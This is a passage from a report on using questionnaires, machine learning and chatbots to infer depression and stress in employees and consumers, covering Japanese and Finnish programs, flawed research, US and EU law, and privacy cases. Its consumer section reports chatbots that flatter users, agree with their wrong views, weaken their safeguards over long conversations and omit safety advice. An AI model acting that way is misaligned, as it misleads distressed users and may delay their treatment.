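Employees can consent to sharing their results with their employer only after seeing them, so a signature collected before or during the survey is not valid, according to a summary of an expert panel's report, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ストレスチェック制度に関する検討会報告書の概要*. However, asking for the doctor's interview counts as consent. At the University of Aizu, employees use a single form to request the interview and release the result, which the university may use only to manage the employee's health. The supervisor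 therefore could not have the interview that the law guarantees without her employer learning of her high score.

This may be one reason why few people ask for the interview. A case report, Kitasato University's *社内完結型オプトアウト面談と KPI 経営連動により早期介入体制を確立した大規模製造拠点の事例*, describes a factory with about 2,700 employees, 97% to 98% of whom take the survey. About 11%, or roughly 290 people, had high-stress results, but only a handful saw a doctor at their own request. The factory responded by making interviews with health staff the default, so employees who don't want one have to decline.

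Kawakami and Tsutsumi found only weak evidence for the parts of the program that the law enforces most strictly. In one randomized trial, telling workers their survey results did not reduce their stress. They also found no convincing evidence that an interview with a non-psychiatrist doctor prevents mental health problems. They found better evidence for improving working conditions and training managers, which the law enforces less strictly. According to older figures in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ストレスチェック制度の実施状況*, only about half of the larger workplaces that ran the survey analyzed the results by group and used them.

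### Predictions in Finnish occupational health care

Terveystalo, a Finnish healthcare company, provides occupational health services to employers. Haavisto, Väänänen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting mental health diagnoses with machine learning based on questionnaire survey data*, used health questionnaires from 11,828 of its clients to predict who would receive a psychiatric diagnosis within two years. Their model, built with the conventional decision-tree program XGBoost, did markedly better than one based only on age and sex.

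Seven questions, chosen from more than a hundred, predicted diagnoses almost as well as the full questionnaire, according to the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health (2022), Terveystalo's research partner. They included questions about stress, daytime exhaustion, sadness and anxiety. Much of the predictive information came from symptoms, as with the Japanese sick-leave model. A diagnosis also requires seeing a doctor, so the higher rate of diagnosis among women could partly reflect a greater willingness to seek help.

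The two partners describe the model's limits differently. The institute said the model contains "too much uncertainty" at the individual level and suggested using it to identify risk groups and plan services. Terveystalo's *AI learns to predict mental health diagnoses* says that questionnaire answers cannot yet predict individual cases "with complete confidence". That is a much weaker warning, since no test gives complete confidence. Neither account describes the company using the model to pick out individual employees.

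A competitor, Mehiläinen, does use predictions about individuals. Its *Wellbeing Radar* describes an algorithm that uses records from occupational health visits to estimate how likely a person is, within the next year, to seek support for their ability to work. People with a high estimate receive a voluntary questionnaire about sleep, lifestyle, coping and health. A nurse learns of the prediction only if the person answers, and then contacts them to discuss what help they need. Employees can opt out at any time, and the employer receives no data.

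This design is more careful than giving a manager a list of names. But the algorithm predicts who will seek support rather than who needs it, so an employee who is ill and would never ask for help may get a low estimate. The system also can't help someone with no relevant visits on record.

Other providers ask about symptoms directly. *Using online wellness assessment to screen for risk of lowered work ability* (Kauppi, Korpela and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an online wellness survey could screen for burnout, depression and anxiety in 709 employees. *Associations of depressive symptoms and psychosocial working conditions with sickness absences* examines a Finnish questionnaire used in pre-employment checks. It covers depressive symptoms, which applicants have an obvious reason to hide.

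### A stress report for managers

In *Happy work*, Zhang, Qi and Imran (2022) proposed giving managers a report on workers' stress. They argued that stress questionnaires are hard to collect and distorted by workers' subjectivity, so they trained a neural network to estimate stress from personnel data instead. They reported 71.2% accuracy.

That figure measures how well the network predicts job satisfaction, not stress. The data came from Kaggle and described 500 workers by age, department, education, job level, performance rating, awards, salary and similar facts. The network predicted whether each worker was labelled "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and the researchers treated that label as the worker's stress status, though a worker can like a job and still be exhausted by it. The paper calls the data "real-world" but doesn't say which employer they came from or how satisfaction was measured.

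The accuracy figure is also imprecise. It is the highest result on the validation data, which contained only 100 workers, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. On the final test data, the network correctly classified 69.5% of satisfied workers and 68.9% of unsatisfied workers. The researchers also appear to have chosen the network's size by comparing test results, which tends to inflate those results.

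A second model predicted satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 for 14,999 workers. One of its inputs was whether the worker had left the company, but a manager can't know in advance which current staff will leave. The paper reports a "prediction loss" of 11.1 without giving a unit. The figure can't be in points on the satisfaction scale, where an error can't exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues wanted managers to use the report to make "a proper decision" and reduce the effects of mental health problems, but they did not say what that decision should be. No step in their procedure, from collecting data to testing the network, involves asking the workers. For future work, they suggested a predictor that covers more mental illnesses.

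### What is in use and what is research

The table separates working systems from research. For the research models, the last column gives what the researchers proposed.

| System | Stage | Method | Who sees an individual's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Stress Check | In use nationwide | Fixed scoring rule | Employee and survey staff; employer only with consent |
| Mehiläinen's Wellbeing Radar | In use | Prediction algorithm, type not stated | A nurse, if the employee answers the questionnaire |
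| Diagnosis model of Haavisto and colleagues | Research | XGBoost | No individual use proposed |
| Sick-leave model of Inoue and colleagues | Research | Logistic regression | Occupational health staff |
| Video model of Doki and colleagues | Research prototype | Decision trees | Employee; employer sees group data only |
| Stress predictor of Zhang and colleagues | Research | Neural network | Manager |

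None of the published descriptions mentions a language model. Varje, Väänänen and colleagues (2026) also found none in the 92 studies they reviewed in *Machine learning in the analysis of mental health at work*, but they note that their search terms did not include language models, so they could have missed some. Only seven of the studies checked predictions against clinical or official records, and most relied on workers' self-reports.

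However, a manager who has no special system can still paste a row of survey answers into a chatbot and ask for an opinion, and nobody may ever find out. No published survey appears to have measured how often this happens.

### How a prediction can harm an employee

Suppose the supervisor has told nobody at work about her mood. Her manager enters her shifts, sick days and survey answers into a chatbot, and it replies that she is probably depressed. The manager then has a claim about her health that she cannot correct because she does not know about it. When a better job opens up, the manager chooses someone who seems more resilient, and she is told only that she did not get it.

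If the employer passed over all 195 people the lifestyle model flagged, 135 of them would lose a chance at promotion because of an illness they don't have. It would be no fairer to pass over the other 60 because they do have it.

Employers have used health information in employment decisions without AI. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service center had recorded details of employees' illnesses and private lives, and the company had used these records in decisions about their employment. In the United States, the rental company Rent-A-Center assessed employees seeking promotion with questions from the MMPI, a personality test that clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders, and some employees lost their chance of promotion because of their results. There seems to be no published case of an employer dismissing someone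 or refusing them promotion because a language model inferred that they had depression.

Fear of these consequences can also make the data inaccurate or incomplete. Doki and colleagues cite research showing that employees understate their stress in workplace surveys when they doubt that their answers are anonymous. In *Uptake of Voluntary Occupational Health Care*, at least 70% of the German occupational physicians surveyed thought that employees might decline voluntary health checks for fear of disadvantages at work. Some employees in the same study also worried that a check could threaten their jobs. One Canadian worker quoted in *Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization* feared that using the employer's counseling service would create a "negative, unreliable image" with management.

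When employees underreport symptoms, their health can appear to improve. Suppose the employer gives the PHQ-9 to its 1,000 staff. If everyone answered honestly, it would flag 85 of the 100 depressed employees and 135 who are not depressed, 220 in total. If a third of those 85 play down their symptoms enough to fall below the cutoff, the total drops to about 192. The company could then report a 13% fall in depression, although nobody's health has changed. The Japanese factory made group results a management target, so a manager's performance rating there could depend on the survey. A manager in that position has little reason to question the fall.

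A negative prediction could also give an employer an excuse to leave working conditions as they are. If the model predicts that a supervisor isn't depressed, the company might conclude that her 52-hour week and night shifts are acceptable, even though the prediction doesn't show that her schedule is safe. No study appears to have tested whether employers reason this way. The risk would be greater if predictions replaced surveys, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, because surveys give staff a chance to report an impossible workload or a bullying boss.

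### Consent, silence and blame

Supporters of prediction argue that it is better to offer help before someone is too ill to work. According to Terveystalo, mental health problems are the leading cause of long sick leave in Finland. Inoue and colleagues add that occupational health staff have limited time and could use a risk ranking to decide whom to contact first. They suggest following up everyone above a chosen risk level or, where staff are short, only the 30 employees at highest risk.

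Critics reply that employees can't consent freely if refusing might cost them their jobs. Refusal is often visible, too. When 97% to 98% of a factory's 2,700 employees take a survey, only about 50 to 80 people don't, and a suspicious manager could wonder why. Japan's rule helps by requiring consent to come after the result, when employees know what they would be revealing. Mehiläinen's system goes further by not telling the employer who ignored the questionnaire. But its algorithm analyzes people's records before the questionnaire arrives, so anyone who hasn't opted out beforehand controls only what happens to the prediction.

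People also disagree about whether employers should infer something that an employee chose not to say. Few people object when a doctor notices that a patient looks exhausted and draws conclusions from it, but the patient went to the doctor for help, and the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest and keep the information private. A manager who decides on promotions is not in that position. An inference could still help someone who hasn't recognized their own depression, but most people given feedback in the DISCOVER trial already suspected that they might be depressed. If employees are similar, many of those who say nothing at work are keeping quiet deliberately.

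A third objection is that predictions about individuals treat strain as a personal weakness. Kawakami and Tsutsumi contrast Japan's approach with Europe's, where employers often survey staff anonymously and look for problems in the work itself. A list of 30 high-risk employees directs attention to those 30 people, even if they all work the same bad shifts. Inoue and colleagues also suggest teaching supervisors the model's seven risk factors so that they can spot early signs of distress. One of the seven is being young, so a supervisor who learned the list could start to see younger staff as fragile, although very few of them will go on leave.

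Group-level reports answer this objection best, because they can show that one department is under more strain than another without naming anyone. In Japan, the groups must have more than 10 people, but that doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose one report gives an average stress score of 14 for all 12 people in the warehouse, and another gives an average of 13 for the 11 who are not supervisors. The totals are 168 and 143, so the supervisor's score must be 25. To prevent this, the survey provider would have to avoid publishing averages for overlapping groups.

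Keeping individual results within the health service addresses employees' fear of losing a promotion, provided that the service is independent of management. It works less well if a visit to the company doctor reveals that an employee had a high score. Offering everyone a short interview would solve this, because attendance would no longer indicate a high score, but it would take far more staff time.

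None of these safeguards makes a prediction more accurate, so false reassurance remains a risk.

### US law

The Americans with Disabilities Act covers employers with at least 15 employees. It forbids them to ask applicants about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a job offer. For current employees, such questions and examinations must be job-related and necessary for the business. The Act makes an exception for voluntary health programs, but employers must keep the answers confidential and separate from personnel files.

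An employer that requires staff to fill in the PHQ-9 is asking about a possible disability. Lifestyle questions are harder to classify. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, considers whether a question is likely to reveal a disability. Its guidance on job applicants allows an employer to ask whether someone drinks alcohol, but generally not how much. The question that the supervisor answered with "ten drinks a week" could therefore be a problem, but one about exercise probably would not be.

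Congress wrote the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990 with questions and examinations in mind, so it is less clear how the Act applies to a model that analyzes answers the employer already has. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center's use of the MMPI was a medical examination, even though the company said it was measuring personality traits. One factor was that the test was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. A prompt asking whether an employee has major depression has the same purpose, so a court could reach the same conclusion, but none appears to have ruled on such a case.

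The Act also generally protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have an impairment. An employer who dismisses the supervisor because of a false alarm could therefore be breaking the law.

It remains unclear when a wellness program is voluntary. The EEOC once allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of an employee's own health insurance. In 2017, a federal court found that the agency had not justified this limit, and the agency later removed the rule. An employee who would lose a large discount by declining to answer health questions may feel they have little choice.

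### EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of health data unless a specific exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which reveals sensitive facts indirectly gets the same protection as information which states them. In 2024, it applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy medicines, even where the buyer is only probably the patient. A record assigning the supervisor a 30% probability of depression is therefore very likely to be health data, whether or not she is ill.

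Explicit consent is one exception, but European data protection authorities think employees can rarely give it freely because they depend on their employer. Another exception covers occupational medicine carried out by professionals bound by secrecy. A health service like Mehiläinen's can try to rely on this exception, but it doesn't cover managers who use a chatbot themselves.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that have serious effects and are based only on automated processing. An employer may not be able to avoid this rule by having a manager approve each result. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily.

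The EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, voices or other bodily and behavioral measurements. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines say that the ban covers inferring emotions from how someone types, but not from the content of written text. A model that predicts stress from questionnaire answers about sleep and working hours therefore appears to fall outside the ban.

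A system like the one Doki and colleagues tested in Japan, which analyzes facial expressions and voices, would be much riskier to use in the EU. Under the guidelines' narrow interpretation, the medical exception does not cover systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. Adding heart rate from a smartwatch to the supervisor's record could also bring a stress predictor under the ban.

Questionnaire models can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if they are intended for decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating how people perform and behave at work. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and test its accuracy. Employers must arrange human oversight and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide on promotions can take on the developer's duties.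 A confidential tool that only offers employees support may fall outside the employment category, depending on its intended purpose, though a tool sold for diagnosis may also have to meet medical-device rules.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them for employment systems to December 2, 2027, at the latest, so employers need to check the amended text for the current date. The ban on emotion inference and the GDPR's rules on health data do not depend on that date.

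## Use by consumers

A person who asks a chatbot about her own mood is in a better position than an employee whose manager secretly asks a chatbot about the employee's mood. She decides what to disclose, reads the answer herself and can ask a follow-up question. But no nurse or doctor checks the answer, and she may act on it within minutes.

### How many people ask

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. This matches a November 2025 RAND survey of 1,009 young people, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Advisory Board, *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health*, 2026). Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults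 use AI chatbots* (2025) reported an earlier, lower estimate.

Figures for adults vary more, partly because surveys use different questions and cover different groups. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten of 5,119 US adults used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of adults have used chatbots for mental health advice.

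*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had used it for help with their mental health. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), so a third of users would be about one adult in six. The psychiatrist Wei (2025) told a congressional committee that recent surveys suggest 25% to 50% of people use language models for mental health, far above Pew's figure.

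None of these surveys counts people who ask a chatbot whether they are ill. Asking for advice before a difficult conversation with a boss, for example, is seeking support rather than an assessment. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) comes closer. It reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which a quarter said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, but the question covered every kind of illness. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* describes a separate survey in which 24% of recent users of AI for health had asked about mental health or emotional concerns. As a rough guess, if the same share applied to people who use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, about 6% of US adults would be using them to assess their own mental health.

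Pew also found that 15% of adults said they used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. False reassurance from a chatbot could keep some of them from making an appointment.

### Apps that already hold the data

Many people have phones and watches that already record their habits, so they don't have to type them in. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can connect to medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health. A user can then ask about months of sleep and activity at once. OpenAI said the product was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

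In 2023, Apple added the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety, to its Health app. iPhone owners can report their symptoms directly on the same device that counts their steps. A chatbot that reads their sleep records has to guess their mood, and the tests on watch and phone data described earlier give little reason to prefer that guess to questionnaire answers.

### "Am I depressed?"

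Suppose the supervisor opens a chatbot after a night shift and asks whether she is depressed. She lists her 52-hour week, five and a half hours of sleep, weekly exercise and ten drinks, and adds that it is probably just the shifts. She doesn't mention that she has felt worthless for a month and no longer enjoys seeing her friends. The chatbot could easily reply that her account sounds like exhaustion from shift work, and suggest a regular bedtime and less alcohol.

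Each sentence of that reply might be reasonable given what she wrote, but the reply would still miss a probable case of depression, mainly because of what she left out. In the essays that Ganesan and colleagues studied, people wrote specifically about whether they had been depressed, yet they mentioned only about a quarter of the PHQ-9 symptoms, and a list of habits would contain fewer.

A model's score on complete case descriptions overstates what people get from it in conversation. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, first released in 2025, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some participants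 left out important details, and some ignored correct suggestions. The scenarios concerned general medicine and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may not apply to depression today.

Her remark about the shifts could also influence the answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models factual questions and sometimes added that the user thought a particular wrong answer was right, but wasn't sure. Adding this opinion lowered accuracy by up to 27% for Llama 2, the most affected model. That model is very old, but GAO still describes chatbots as agreeable and flattering, and notes that there is no universal switch to turn this off.

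A chatbot can also become more agreeable over a long conversation. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested therapy chatbots on the companion service Character.AI. It reports in *No license required* (2026) that the chatbots didn't challenge unhealthy thoughts and that their safeguards could weaken over time. If the supervisor keeps returning to her shift schedule, a chatbot like these might express more certainty that the schedule explains everything. It might instead agree that she is ill if she is convinced of that.

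Nobody knows how often mental health chatbots are sycophantic outside tests. An August 2026 review of 119 papers, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), concluded that it remains unclear how often these chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users.

Finally, a free conversation may not include any validated questions. A clinician would ask about low mood and loss of interest even if the supervisor mentioned only her sleep. GPT-4o gave fewer wrong diagnoses when Sarma and colleagues made it work through a fixed set of such questions. A chatbot can ask them, but a user who doesn't know about them can't tell when it has skipped them.

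Models newer than GPT-4o can also miss what a clinician would notice. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes how the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory spent four months testing ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. They concluded that all four failed to properly recognize or respond to conditions that affect young people (*Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support*, Axios, 2025). The developers have since replaced these versions.

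### Invented facts and missing advice

A reply can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, measured this with 2,075 artificial messages written as if by people seeking help. Each message combined a topic, a situation (some came from online support forums) and, in some cases, details about the person or an emotional tone, such as hopeless or confused. GPT-4o wrote the messages from these elements, and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, answered them.

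Three people then checked each answer for hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination was a false clinical statement or an invented resource. An omission was important advice that the message called for but the answer left out, including safety advice the user hadn't requested.

| Topic | Messages | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
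| Living with depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Living with anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| All ten topics | 2,075 | 6.5% | 13.2% |

Omissions were about twice as common as hallucinations overall. Crisis messages had the highest omission rate, but the more numerous depression messages led to slightly more omissions in total (65, compared with 59). Ni and colleagues argue that omissions are more deceptive than hallucinations. A reader can look up a suspicious claim about a drug, but a warm and coherent answer gives no sign that something is missing.

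To find out what led to these errors, the researchers paired messages that produced an omission with similar messages that didn't. In the messages that produced omissions, the descriptions of the situation were longer (21.6 words versus 12.9), harder to read, and contained more ambiguous pronouns and expressions of uncertainty. Personal details such as age or education made no significant difference.

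According to the abstract, emotional tone also mattered. The paper's predictive model supports this, but tone made no significant difference in the paired comparison, which included only 135 of the 273 omissions. The evidence about long and complicated messages is therefore stronger. It is also worrying, because a distressed person is more likely to write a rambling message than a neat test question.

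The study is a limited guide to self-assessment because GPT-4o wrote the messages, the researchers tested only one model, and they did not count how often it wrongly told someone they were well. A stronger model might omit much less.

### Access and false reassurance

One argument for letting people assess themselves with a chatbot is that it is hard to see a professional. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025) states that more than a third of Americans live in an area with an official shortage of mental health staff, and that one in four adults with a mental illness reports an unmet need for treatment. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) adds that many providers don't accept insurance, which leaves people with few options even when a clinic is nearby.

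Users give similar reasons. Among the recent users described by HealthDay, 27% didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% couldn't pay and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In Pew's June survey, 18% of all adults, or about half of those who used chatbots for health, had used them for health information they felt uncomfortable talking about. The supervisor might well tell a chatbot about her drinking before she told the company doctor.

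The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone with no affordable clinic loses little if a chatbot wrongly tells her she is well, although the answer may stop her looking for help elsewhere. Someone who was about to call her doctor could lose months of treatment. A correct warning helps only if the person can find care afterward. The DISCOVER trial found no clear improvement from telling people about a positive PHQ-9 result.

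People may be satisfied with health information from a chatbot even when it is wrong. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but a depressed person who is told that she is only tired may find that helpful too. The public as a whole is more doubtful, with 36% of adults thinking that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thinking the opposite.

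The arguments about cost and embarrassment apply equally to the PHQ-9, which is free, private and takes a few minutes. They support self-assessment in general, but not specifically the use of a chatbot to infer depression from habits. Unlike a form, a chatbot can explain a score and help someone prepare for an appointment. It could still do both if it asked the PHQ-9's nine questions word for word and added up the answers. The result should be about as accurate as the paper version if people answer a chatbot as honestly as they answer a form.

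### What developers promise

Developers' policies mostly limit the developers' responsibility and contain little about accuracy. OpenAI's policy of late 2025 bans the use of its products for tailored medical advice that requires a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, but ChatGPT still answers health questions. Law360 summarized the policy more broadly, as a ban on medical advice that requires a license.

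Under Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, businesses that used Claude to offer the public medical diagnosis or mental health guidance had to have a qualified professional review the output. The policy exempted wellness advice on topics such as sleep, stress and exercise. The supervisor's question involves both categories, since it lists habits and asks for a diagnosis.

The tests that developers publish cover other risks. In October 2025, OpenAI reported how its models handled signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence on the chatbot. These tests don't measure how often a model recognizes ordinary depression in someone who is still going to work. No major developer appears to have published a current model's sensitivity and specificity for depression, so users have no figure to compare with the PHQ-9's 85%.

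Courts may have to decide how much a disclaimer protects a company. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

### Where wellness ends in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. As of November 2026, it had not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health care, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It has authorized other mental health software, including a computer game for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, a program that helps doctors diagnose autism in young children, and an app that patients use alongside antidepressants.

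Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Its examples include an app, very similar to the supervisor's record, that tracks a user's sleep, work and exercise routine, which "may help living well with anxiety". Such an app can stay outside device regulation unless it claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

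The guidance also covers products, such as watches, that use sensors to estimate body measurements. These products are allowed to relate their readings to sleep, activity or stress, and to suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful. But the suggestion must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. The guidance excludes products intended for screening or diagnosis. The table applies these rules to messages that an app might send the supervisor.

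| Message | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| "Your sleep was shorter than usual this week." | Wellness |
| "Your stress score is high." | Wellness, if the score is not presented as a clinical measure |
| "You may find it helpful to talk to a health professional." | Wellness |
| "You have a 30% chance of depression." | Outside wellness |
| "We found no sign of depression." | Outside wellness |

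Telling users they don't have a condition is a screening result, just as a warning is, so an app can't stay within the FDA's wellness category by reporting only negative results. Stress is treated more leniently because it isn't a disease, so an app could use the same data to produce a "stress score" without any check of its accuracy. The FDA says that a product's inclusion in the wellness category doesn't establish that it is safe or effective.

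A prediction outside the wellness category may still avoid FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a separate exclusion for software that advises health professionals. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or medical sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
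4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A program that read the supervisor's questionnaire answers and explained its reasoning might qualify if her doctor used it. The same program would fail the third condition if she used it on her own phone, because she is not a health professional.

The FDA says that its existing policies still apply to software for patients, and that it doesn't enforce the device rules for some low-risk functions. Under its policy on mobile medical apps, these functions include a checklist of common symptoms that produces a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. The maker of a depression app might argue that the app does much the same. The argument would be weaker for an app that reads only sleep and working hours, since these aren't symptoms of depression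 that the user has reported.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers don't sell them to diagnose depression, even though people use them for that. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that this everyday use complicates the concept of "intended use". Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a "legal gray zone" in which companies avoid regulation through wellness marketing and disclaimers. A specialized app could therefore become a medical device by telling a user "this sounds like depression", while a general chatbot gives the same answer to millions of people without review.

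The FDA put such questions to its digital health advisers in November 2025. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that some panel members seemed shocked by the questions.

### State and European rules

US states have moved faster. Legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, though many concern companionship and children. Three laws from 2025 deal directly with mental health:

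- Illinois forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. The law's definition of therapy includes diagnosis.
- Nevada forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide professional mental health care.
- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell them.

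These laws mainly target products presented as therapists. It is less clear how far they apply to a general-purpose chatbot that answers one question about depression.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose. It excludes lifestyle and well-being software but explicitly covers software intended to diagnose or predict disease. An app sold to predict depression from sleep data would therefore count as a medical device. Software that informs diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale.

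### What can happen to the answers

People who use chatbots for health are divided about privacy. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. Many may not know that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers doctors, insurers and their contractors but generally not chatbot companies. HIPAA protects the record if the supervisor tells her doctor about her drinking, but if she tells a general-purpose chatbot, her protection depends mostly on the company's privacy policy, consumer law and the state she lives in.

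Promises of privacy are not always reliable, as two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show. The online therapy company BetterHelp asked new users about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private. In 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had shared email addresses and health questionnaire information with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. An email address alone identified someone as seeking therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

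In 2024, the FTC accused Cerebral, which offered online mental health treatment, of passing data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral had also mailed postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. The company agreed to pay more than $7 million and accepted a ban on using health information for most advertising.

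Both companies provided care through human therapists or clinicians, but a chatbot can collect even more detail. Deleting a conversation may not remove it from the company's servers. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for several months, including deleted ones, as evidence in a copyright case.

A company can also fail and sell its users' data. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), and the proposed sale included its users' chats. Attorneys general from 42 states objected (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363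 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. If the court approves the sale, adults who told the chatbots about their depression will have to rely on the buyer, a company they did not choose, to keep those conversations private.
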